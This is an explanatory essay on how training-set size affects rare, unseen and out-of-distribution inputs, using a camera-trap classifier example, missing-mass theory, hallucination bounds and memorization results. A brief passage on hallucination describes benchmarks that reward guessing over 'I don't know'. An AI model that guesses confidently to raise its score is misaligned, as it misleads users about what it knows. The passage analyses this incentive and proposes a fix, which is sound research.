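# Does More Training Data Expose or Hide Rare and Out-of-Distribution Cases?

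## What counts as rare, unseen and out of distribution

Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that names the animals in photographs, a developer collects labeled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its answers mostly match the labels. Such programs now read medical scans, filter online comments and answer questions in ordinary language. They tend to do worst on inputs that were rare or missing in the examples, and researchers disagree about how more data affects those inputs. It may help the model handle them, or it may leave them as difficult as before and make them harder to notice.

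Ecologists leave camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or movement, in the field for months. They then use a classifier, a model that assigns each input a label from a list, to name the species in the pictures. Suppose a conservation group trains a classifier on 200,000 photographs from one reserve, where every camera uses a white flash at night. A species of weasel appears in two of the photographs. A small forest cat also lives in the reserve, but no camera has photographed it yet. Next spring the group will add an infrared camera, whose night pictures will be black and white, like those of Australian wildlife in *Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology* (2024). The classifier will have trouble with the weasel, the cat and the infrared pictures, for different reasons.

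### The sample and its source

The 200,000 photographs are the training set. The training distribution is the source behind them (this reserve, these cameras, these seasons), which gives every possible picture some probability of appearing. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) gives the standard formal version, in which a training set of size n consists of n pairs (x, y), each an input and its correct label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution P. The learning algorithm receives only the pairs, not P. Independence is an idealisation here, since one passing deer may trigger several frames in a row.

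A tail case is an input that the training distribution produces only rarely, such as the weasel. An unseen case is one that the training distribution can produce but that is not in the training set, such as the forest cat. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source that differs from the training distribution, no matter how large the training set is. The infrared pictures are OOD, while pictures from the old flash cameras are in-distribution (ID).

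Chance alone can account for the difference between the weasel and the cat. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any given photograph. In 200,000 independent photographs, each would appear twice on average, but the probability that a given one of them never appears is (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000, or about 13.5%. With two million photographs, that probability falls to about two in a billion. The combined probability of everything still absent from the sample is called the missing mass, and it has its own theory. Taking more photographs would not help with the infrared pictures, because the group's flash cameras would never produce one.

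The cutoff for calling a case rare is a matter of convention. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of rare facts in text-trained systems, find no single agreed definition and point out that a fact that is rare on the general web may be elementary in materials science. Camera-trap researchers usually define rarity by the number of images. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) covers 206 species, from the common African giant pouched rat to the rare Indonesian mountain weasel. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, treat a species as rare when it has fewer than 10 images in an interval of about a month. Rarity in this sense has no necessary link to theoretical anomalies, which are observations that conflict with an accepted theory and may be quite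 common.

### When the source changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs that a system meets in testing or use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes a shift as a change in a mixture. Each camera, hospital or country is a domain with its own distribution P₁, P₂ and so on, and the training distribution is a weighted sum, q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …, where each weight is a domain's share of the data. A shift changes the weights. If a domain's weight rises from zero, as with the infrared camera, the model meets inputs from outside its training source. If only the shares of existing domains change, every picture may still look familiar. For example, if the group moved half its cameras to a marsh full of weasels, each weasel picture might resemble one that the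 old sites could have produced, but a species that hardly affected the error rate before would now dominate it.

There is therefore no sharp line between rare and out-of-distribution cases. Koh and colleagues mention a hybrid, a domain that is present in training "at a very low frequency". If one of the reserve's old cameras had used infrared for a week, the training data would include some infrared pictures, and the new camera's pictures would be much closer to the weasel's case. A new camera also usually changes several things at once. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night infrared pictures from Japanese farmland, treats region, camera placement, illumination and stills versus video as separate axes of shift.

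Much of the research literature defines "OOD" by label rather than by source, and the two definitions can give opposite answers for the same case. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, so P(x) differs between training and test, but the rule that links inputs to labels, P(y|x), stays fixed. In semantic shift, the test inputs belong to classes absent from training. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, most work on detecting OOD inputs looks only for semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark in that field, therefore counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution (ID), because "dog" is a known label. By that convention, an infrared picture of a familiar deer would be ID, and the forest cat would be OOD if the classifier had no label for it. If OOD is defined by source, the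 deer picture is OOD and the cat is ID. The label convention suits a programmer who must decide when a classifier should decline to answer. The source matters more when studying the effects of more data, because further samples from the same source will eventually include the cat but never the infrared deer.

### Error, and how it moves with data

Error is the average penalty for wrong answers over a distribution. If each wrong name counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the error is the probability that the classifier misnames a picture drawn from that distribution. ID error is the error over the training distribution, and OOD error is the error over a different one. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured both in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures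 taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region, with much the same animals. On whole images that contained an animal, the error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

The gap between a model's scores on familiar and new locations can overstate the harm done by the shift. If the new locations are simply harder, say because the animals stand further from the camera, even a classifier trained there would do badly. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend taking both scores from the same test source wherever enough data exists. For their own camera-trap dataset of 182 species, they instead split many cameras at random between training and testing, so neither group should be much harder. Their model's macro F1 score was 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. Macro F1 combines the share of each species' pictures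 that the model finds with the share of its claimed sightings that are right, then averages over species, so each species counts equally however many pictures it has.

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data. Viering and Loog define each point as the expected error over all training sets of that size, so the curve doesn't depend on one particular sample. (Engineers often use the same term for a plot of error against the number of passes through a fixed dataset, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.) The definition assumes that test inputs come from P, but a researcher can also plot OOD error, or error on weasels alone, against the amount of training data. These curves can have different shapes, and error does not always fall as the training set grows. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which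 more training data made a learner worse on average.

### What grows, and who meets the case

"Scale" refers to at least three quantities: the amount of training data, the size of the model (usually measured by its number of adjustable parameters), and the number of times the model is used. These often grow together, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one of them. A larger model can change what the algorithm extracts from the photographs already in the training set, but it doesn't add any photographs of the cat.

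Even the size of the training data is ambiguous, because a count of images leaves out where they came from. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared several classifiers on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. SpeciesNet, a global system trained on more than 65 million images, named the species correctly in 53.0% of them. A regional system trained on 52,292 labelled African images was correct in 90.1%. These figures make the comparison look more uneven than it was. SpeciesNet uses broad labels such as "mammal" when uncertain, and Fergus scored those as errors because a ranger looking for rhinoceros cannot use them. When SpeciesNet did name a species, it was right 93.6% of the time. The regional system also started from a general vision model that had already learned from other images. The result is still a reason to check where a dataset's images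 come from before considering how many there are.

Using a model more often tends to expose it to more rare cases, even if the model doesn't change. A Welsh farm in Fergus's paper has processed close to 50,000 pictures, and his group's own deployments together have processed more than a million. An animal with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each picture would appear an average of 0.5 times in the farm's pictures and more than ten times in the group's.

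Whether a case is exposed also depends on who or what it is exposed to. The learner (the algorithm and the model it fits) is exposed to the cases in the training set. The tester sees a case in the test set, if there are enough examples to score. The operator, who runs the system, notices a case in deployment (use on real inputs outside testing) only if something draws attention to it.

A case can be in a model's training data and still be unseen by the people who test or use the model. Fergus's regional classifier was trained on 33 kinds of animal, but seven of them, including the giant pangolin, do not occur in his test pictures. The test could show that the classifier mistook 76 aardvarks for giant pangolins, but not how often it would miss a real one, although giant pangolins are among the animals that conservation groups most want to hear about. Operators can also miss cases for more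 mundane reasons. An early version of Fergus's alerting software opened a slowly arriving picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the fragment and sent no alert, so a ranger could not distinguish the failure from a quiet night.

### Two senses of "cover"

When developers speak of a dataset's coverage, they mean the cases it includes. But data can also hide cases, which is just as common and can happen while every reported metric improves.

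Suppose 99.9% of the pictures given to a classifier show common animals and 0.1% are tail cases. After training on more data, its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% on the common animals but falls from 20% to 10% on the tail cases.

| Group | Share of pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors per million, before | Errors per million, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common animals | 99.9% | 99% | 99.5% | 9,990 | 4,995 |
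| Tail cases | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 800 | 900 |
| All pictures | 100% | 98.92% | 99.41% | 10,790 | 5,895 |

The overall score is the weighted sum, which rises from 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.9892 to 0.999 × 0.995 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.9941. The classifier now makes just over half as many mistakes, so it looks better overall, but its accuracy on rare animals has halved from 20% to 10%. That drop lowers the overall score by only one hundredth of a percentage point. A drop to zero would have lowered it by two hundredths.

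An average that gives both groups equal weight would have revealed the problem, since it drops from 59.5% to 54.75%. But to calculate it, a tester must know which groups to separate and have enough pictures of each. A random test set of 10,000 pictures would contain about ten tail cases, of which the classifier would get two right before and one right after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Medical researchers call the general problem hidden stratification. Badhe and colleagues describe how a system for reading scans can have high overall accuracy but consistently miss a rare and aggressive type of cancer.

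A test set can also hide failures when its pictures are too similar to the training pictures. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes repeatedly, so a model can learn to associate a species with them. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on classifiers for British wildlife, cites work by Beery and colleagues and warns that testing on new pictures from the training cameras greatly overestimates accuracy at new sites. Adding more pictures from those cameras to the test set would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

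### Two expectations

Some researchers and engineers expect that enough varied data will leave little that is unfamiliar. Developers can collect data from more kinds of sources as well as more data overall, and once a dataset includes images from flash and infrared cameras on every continent, images like these are no longer OOD. Rare cases also become numerous in absolute terms, since a thousandth of a billion pictures is a million pictures. A model doesn't need an example of everything if varied examples teach it features that carry over to the next camera. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) notes that image collections gathered from the web already contain the blur and compression damage that researchers once added to photographs by hand to make unfamiliar test inputs.

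Others expect unfamiliar cases to keep appearing. Common things fill a growing dataset first, and Badhe and colleagues argue that each rarer fact is harder to learn than the last. The source of the data also changes as manufacturers release new sensors and animals migrate. Even at one fixed camera, Jeon and colleagues found marked changes in backgrounds and species from one interval to the next. On this view, a larger dataset is a better record of a world that has since changed. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) states that almost any model moved to a new site, with new cameras and vegetation, will lose some accuracy.

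Both sides can cite the same results. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name over 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps without site-specific training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because one usually concerns the share of inputs that are unfamiliar and the other concerns the number of unfamiliar inputs. If the chance of an unfamiliar input falls tenfold while the number of uses grows a hundredfold, operators will meet ten times as many unfamiliar inputs as before. The remaining disagreement is about how fast the unfamiliar share shrinks as data accumulates, how far learning carries over to sources that nobody sampled, and how quickly new sources appear.

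## How much stays unseen as a dataset grows

For a single fixed source, mathematicians can calculate how fast the unfamiliar share shrinks. They use an urn scheme, a model in which each draw picks one item from a list of distinct items, such as the species in a reserve, the words of a language or statements of fact. Item j has the same probability p_j on every draw, and a dataset consists of n independent draws. The missing mass is the chance that the next draw will be an item not yet in the dataset.

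Item j escapes all n draws with probability (1 − p_j)^n, and when it does, it adds p_j to the missing mass. Averaged over all possible datasets of size n, the expected missing mass is therefore

E[M_n] = Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)^n

Common items add almost nothing to this sum because they have almost certainly appeared. A very rare item has probably not appeared, but it also adds little because its probability is so small. An item adds the most when p_j = 1/(n + 1), which is the probability at which it would appear about once in a dataset of that size. After 200,000 photographs from the reserve, a species with a 1 in 10 million chance per picture adds about 1 in 10 million to the missing mass, and a thousand such species would add about 1 in 10,000.

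### What singletons measure

The formula requires the probabilities, which a dataset's owner doesn't know. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published an estimate that requires only counts. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by n.

Suppose the first ten photographs from a new camera each show one animal: four deer, two boar, two foxes, one badger and one weasel. Two species, the badger and the weasel, appear only once, so the estimate is 2/10, or a 20% chance that the next photograph shows a sixth species.

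This works because any one of the ten photographs can be treated as the next draw after the other nine. If that photograph shows the badger, the species is new, because none of the other nine includes it. Only two of the ten photographs would show a new species in this way, since any species with two or more pictures, such as the deer, still appears among the other nine.

The same reasoning gives an exact identity. In n + 1 draws, item j occurs exactly once with probability (n + 1)p_j(1 − p_j)^n. Summing over all items gives the expected number of singletons. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) points out that this equals n + 1 times the expected missing mass after n draws. The estimate from ten photographs is therefore correct on average for the missing mass after nine, and too high by at most 1/10 on average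 for the missing mass after ten. Chance can easily cause a larger error in such a small sample. A second badger in place of one of the deer would have halved the estimate. The paper also proves that for heavy-tailed sources, where rare items hold much of the probability, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Repeated records distort the count. If the badger sets off the camera three times in one visit, it no longer counts as a singleton and the estimate drops, even though the camera has recorded no additional animals. Text also violates the independence assumption, because each word depends on the words before it.

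The estimate also depends on what counts as an item. No two photographs match pixel for pixel, so if every distinct image is an item, every item is a singleton and the estimated unseen share is 100%. A model may still handle an unseen item correctly, which is one reason forecasts of rare failures need more than a count of singletons.

### Heavy tails and growing datasets

Predicting the missing mass at larger n requires an assumption about the tail. A common one is a power law, in which the j-th most common item has probability p_j = Cj^(−a). The exponent a must exceed 1 for the probabilities to have a finite sum, and the constant C makes that sum equal 1. With a larger a, the probabilities fall faster as j increases.

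The growth rates follow from a rough cutoff. Items with probability well above 1/n have mostly appeared, and items well below it mostly have not. Setting Cj^(−a) equal to 1/n puts the cutoff at rank J = (Cn)^(1/a). The missing mass is then roughly the sum of Cj^(−a) over all ranks beyond J, which an integral approximates as CJ^(1−a)/(a − 1). Since J grows in proportion to n^(1/a),

missing mass ∝ n^(−(a−1)/a)

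Like J, the number of distinct items seen grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/a). The number of items seen exactly once is about n times the missing mass, so it grows at the same rate.

With a = 1.5, the missing mass falls as n^(−1/3), while the numbers of distinct items and singletons grow as n^(2/3). A thousandfold more data therefore cuts the missing mass to a tenth and multiplies both counts by a hundred. If the number of uses also grows a thousandfold, encounters with unseen items grow a hundredfold (1,000 × 1/10).

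Samuel Karlin derived the rigorous version in 1967, in the first systematic study of urn schemes with infinitely many items. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, restate and extend his results, using α = 1/a as the index of the tail. For large n, the number of distinct items approaches Γ(1 − α)(Cn)^α, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The number of singletons approaches α times that figure, and dividing by n again gives the missing mass. The exponents agree with the rough argument, and for a = 1.5 (so α = 2/3 and C ≈ 0.383) the formulas give these values:

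| Draws (n) | Distinct items seen | Singletons | Missing mass | Encounters with unseen items in n uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 141 | 94 | 9.4% | 94 |
| 1 million | 14,100 | 9,420 | 0.94% | 9,420 |
| 1 billion | 1.41 million | 942,000 | 0.094% | 942,000 |

The last two columns give figures for the two expectations about scale, assuming a system handles as many inputs as it had training examples. A customer with a fixed workload of 50,000 inputs would encounter about 4,700 unseen items with the smallest dataset, 470 with the next and 47 with the largest.

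In every row, two-thirds of the distinct items occur only once, and another ninth occur exactly twice. So even in a very large dataset of this kind, most distinct items have only one or two examples.

For a tail with exponent a, cutting the unseen share tenfold takes 10^(a/(a−1)) times as much data, which is 100 times as much for a = 2, 1,000 times for a = 1.5 and 100 billion times for a = 1.1. A dataset's owner can estimate the exponent, because the ratio of singletons to distinct items approaches α when the tail follows a power law. Ben-Hamou and colleagues use that ratio to predict that doubling the sample will add (2^α − 1)/α new items for every singleton. For the dataset of a million draws, a second million would add about 8,300 new items.

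These forecasts assume that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data. A reserve has a finite number of species, and once n is many times larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest species, the missing mass shrinks exponentially. An infinite list can also have a thin tail. If each item is half as probable as the one before, the average number of singletons stays near 1.4 however large the sample, so the missing mass falls roughly as 1/n. If data and use both grew a thousandfold, the number of encounters with unseen items would then stay about the same.

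### From unseen facts to false statements

A language model is a probability distribution over text, and sampling from it produces new text. Developers first fit the model to a large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model often generates plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a minimum rate for some hallucinations from the missing mass.

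Their items are "factoids", plausible statements that may be true or false, such as a claim that a particular person ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, n, which makes it a Good–Turing estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

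rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true factoids to false ones. The last term allows for chance error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Some share of new documents from the source of the training data would contain facts that the training data lacks. This share is the missing mass. A model whose probabilities match the source must put about the same share of its probability on unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and nothing in the training data separates them from the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

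Here, a model matches the source if it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the factoids it generates with about the same probability, then compare that probability with the group's average probability in the source. Miscalibration is the overall discrepancy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every factoid the same probability meets it. It is also impractical to measure for many models, because people can word a single fact in countless ways.

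Several other assumptions are unusually favorable: the training data contains no errors, each document states at most one factoid, the documents are drawn independently from a world that doesn't change, and the model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala expect realistic conditions to produce more hallucination in most respects, though they allow that documents with several facts might produce less.

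The bound also assumes sparsity, meaning that false factoids greatly outnumber true ones. This is easy to accept for lunches, since there are many more meals a person didn't eat last Tuesday than meals they did.

The strongest assumption is regularity, which requires that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source. A looser version lets the most likely unseen factoid be up to r times as likely as the average one, but this multiplies the sparsity term by r.

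Regularity limits the bound to arbitrary facts, which a learner cannot work out from other facts. The inequality 572 < 120,523 may not appear in the training data, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can still get it right. Unseen inequalities are therefore not all equally likely to be true given the data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on them. The same is true of the lunches of someone who eats the same meal in the same place every day.

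The theorem also doesn't explain errors about facts that the training data repeats. The title of a published article usually appears on several web pages, so most titles should not be monofacts (facts that appear only once in the training data). Yet invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

The guaranteed minimum shrinks as data grows. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the last term is about 6.2/√n. If facts follow the power law in the table, a million documents give a monofact rate of 0.94% and a guaranteed minimum hallucination rate of at most 0.32%, even with perfect calibration. A billion documents lower that minimum to about 0.075%. Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law data, a constant fraction of distinct entities often appears exactly once at every scale. The monofact rate still falls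 because its denominator is the number of documents, not the number of distinct entities.

The minimum rate of falsehood can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala construct a very nearly calibrated procedure whose rate is no higher than the monofact rate. It repeats memorized facts most of the time and generates random unseen factoids at the monofact rate. An unseen factoid will occasionally be true, and in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) also use the monofact rate to bound scientific discoveries.

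### Models that can decline to answer

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover a model that receives a question and may answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add both. In their setting each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, and the training data pairs questions with either the correct answer or an abstention. A singleton is now a question that appears with its answer exactly once. Abstentions do not count towards this total, and they do not count as errors when the model produces them. With probability at least 99%,

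error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples.

Birthdays illustrate the improvement. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so at 99% confidence the sparsity term in the 2024 bound would be at least 300/364, or 0.82, which leaves almost no guarantee. The corresponding term in the new bound is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. In Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The formula approaches 20% only for very large datasets. With no calibration gap, it guarantees a rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples and 18.9% for a billion.

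A model that always abstains makes no errors, and the bound allows for this through the calibration gap. To measure the gap, Kalai and colleagues take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/m and compare how often they occur in the model's output and in the training distribution. If people in the training data usually answer the question, a model that always abstains has a large gap, so the bound permits a low error rate.

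Pretraining tends to shrink the gap. If the gap is not zero, scaling the probabilities of those responses up or down would improve the model's score on the pretraining objective, so a flexible model should end up with a small gap. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines to answer anything else would never hallucinate.

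Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, which can reduce both hallucination and calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after further training, which fits that account. But OpenAI measured this only on multiple-choice questions, a much narrower test than calibration over facts.

Scoring can discourage abstention even when a model could use it well. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

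### Hallucination without calibration

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in the 2024 setting and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. Every training statement is true in that setting, so every false statement is an innovation. They then prove a near-converse. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

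rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

If K is a millionth of |U| and δ is 0.01, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so almost all of the new statements are false. This result requires sparsity and the first half of regularity (that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true), but not calibration.

Without the second half of regularity, which concerns expected probabilities, the 2024 bound has an error term that grows with the dataset size n until the bound is useless. That left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's formula doesn't contain n, and they conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. But the innovation rate may fall as the dataset grows, so the theorem does not rule out a steady decline in false statements.

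Das and Srivastava can also state their result in terms of missing mass, but it becomes much weaker. The minimum rate is the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus the miscalibration and a small term. With a million true statements, that is about a millionth of the missing mass, too little to matter in practice.

In small experiments, Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the few words before it. They compared the share of outputs that were new with the share that human judges and four large language models judged unable to pass for a review. The two shares rose and fell together, but Das and Srivastava leave open whether the same holds for modern language models.

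### When the next draw comes from elsewhere

All of these estimates assume that future draws come from the same source as the training data. Suppose instead that item j has probability q_j in deployment. The expected share of unseen inputs is then

Σ_j q_j(1 − p_j)^n

If p_j is zero, (1 − p_j)^n equals 1 for every n, so the item contributes its full weight q_j however large the training set becomes. Suppose an item in the reserve example is a combination of species and camera type, and a tenth of next spring's pictures will come from the infrared camera. Even with a billion flash photographs in the training set, at least 10% of next spring's pictures will show combinations it doesn't contain. The Good–Turing estimate from the flash photographs would be the same whether or not the group bought the infrared camera.

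The estimate can also fail when only the shares change, as with the move to the marsh. If the training set happens to lack a species with a tiny p_j and a large q_j, the old singleton count will greatly understate how often that species turns up.

The bounds on hallucination have the same limit. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of error and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Such a question may be unlikely in the training distribution, and some models may answer it wrongly, but the singleton rate for birthdays cannot be used to estimate how often such errors will occur.

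## What models learn from examples they have seen only a few times

A case stops counting toward the missing mass once it has appeared in the training data. But a classifier trained on two pictures of a weasel may still mislabel the next one, since two pictures among 200,000 hardly affect its average error. How much a model learns from so few examples depends on whether it stores them and on how later training affects what it stored.

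### Why accurate models memorize

Neural networks typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they do much worse on new inputs. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that on long-tailed data, a learner has to memorize labels in this way to get close to the lowest achievable error. Machine learning courses, by contrast, usually present memorization as the opposite of generalization, the ability to give right answers on new inputs.

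Feldman divides the inputs under each label into subpopulations, such as deer in snow or deer seen from behind. If the frequencies of these subpopulations have a long tail, many of them will appear in the dataset exactly once. For example, one of the reserve's 200,000 photographs might show a deer swimming. If swimming deer appear in about one in 200,000 pictures, the cameras will probably record more of them, and a model that has stored the example can name them. If the picture was a one-in-a-billion fluke, storing it is almost useless. One picture can't show which is the case, so a learner that ignores flukes will also ignore useful examples.

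The theorem puts a price on each singleton that the model gets wrong:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ is the average probability of an item that has appeared exactly once in n draws. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 draws, where the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the draws are singletons, or items drawn only once. Getting all the singletons wrong would add about 8 percentage points to the error (0.17 × 0.47), or about 7 if there are ten equally common labels and a tenth of the guesses are right by luck. The lowest achievable error with ten labels is about 15%. This fits the Good–Turing estimate that 17% of new draws would be unseen items, because nine out of ten guesses about those items would be wrong.

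Memorizing singletons helps less as the dataset grows. For the power law with a = 1.5 in the previous section's table, their combined probability is a third of the missing mass, so it falls from about 0.31% after a million draws to 0.031% after a billion.

The same reasoning explains why accurate models memorize some wrong labels. If the only swimming deer in the data is labeled "otter", no other picture contradicts the label, whereas thousands of correctly labeled pictures would contradict the same mistake on an ordinary deer. When labels can be wrong, Feldman multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by the margin by which its observed label is more likely than any other.

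The argument assumes that a model can't make good predictions for a subpopulation without an example from it. If the model can recognize a swimming deer from the features of walking deer, it doesn't need to memorize a picture of a swimming one. The argument also assumes that memorizing one example changes the model's answers on similar inputs, which Feldman calls coupling.

### The first test on real images

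Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by measuring memorization. An example's memorization score is the probability that the model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If a model labels the example correctly 95% of the time after training with it and 20% of the time after training without it, the score is 0.75. The example's influence on a test picture is calculated the same way, but using the model's accuracy on that picture.

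Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those that weren't. They chose this method because leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs. They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures with 100 labels) and ImageNet (photographs with 1,000 labels). In ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples.

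Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorized training picture (with a memorization score of at least 0.25) raised accuracy on a test picture with the same label by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
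| Test pictures that depend on one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. So memorizing these examples mainly improved accuracy on a few test pictures that resembled them.

Some of that benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. When one training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series. The effect was smaller in more than 80% of the pairs, which mostly showed similar scenes from different series, as the theory predicts.

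*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) later tested the theory on language tasks, which it says no one had done before. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes a later information-theoretic proof that learners must memorize singletons, but cautions that it is unclear how far the proof applies to more typical datasets.

### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

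Feldman's theorem quantifies how much a model's error increases when it fails to store an example, whatever the reason. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and it keeps changing them long after seeing a rare example. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies how these limits affect rare tasks, starting with a system simple enough to analyze exactly.

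Huang and colleagues study a system that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task requires the model to pick out its own features from the input, and some features matter more than others. All the tasks share one internal layer, whose width is the number of features it can hold. They define a feature's utility as its task's share of the training data multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. They prove that the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

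Suppose two tasks make up 95% and 5% of the data, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features then have utilities (importance times share of the data) of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth overall. A model of width four learns only features of the common task, although it could easily learn the rare task if trained on that task alone. A model of width five also learns the rare task's main feature.

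A larger dataset from the same source doesn't change this ranking, because it contains both tasks in the same proportions. Raising the rare task's share from 5% to 6% does change it. The rare task's main feature then has a utility of 0.06, just above the common task's fourth feature (0.94/16, or 0.059), so the model of width four will learn the rare task's feature. Huang and colleagues note that adding examples of a target task may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

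The ranking describes the best possible model. Training approaches it in small steps, and rare tasks lose out during those steps. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on that batch, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Forgetting then happens as follows:

1. A batch with rare examples arrives, and the update moves some of the model's limited width toward the rare task's feature.
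2. The next batches contain only common examples. In a narrow model the common tasks still have unlearned features, so their gradients remain strong and pull that width back.
3. By the time the next rare examples arrive, little of the earlier progress remains, and the model starts again.

A wider model already has most of the features it needs for the common tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the common tasks' gradient shrinks as the model explains more of those tasks. The model then keeps the rare feature until it next appears in the data, and can build on it. The model retains the feature if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature that would otherwise take its place. In the example above, the rare feature has lower utility than the common task's fourth feature but higher utility than its fifth.

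Huang and colleagues mixed 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law and trained models of different widths for 100,000 steps. Wider models learned rarer tasks, including one that made up 0.25% of the observations. Training up to ten times longer did not reduce the error further.

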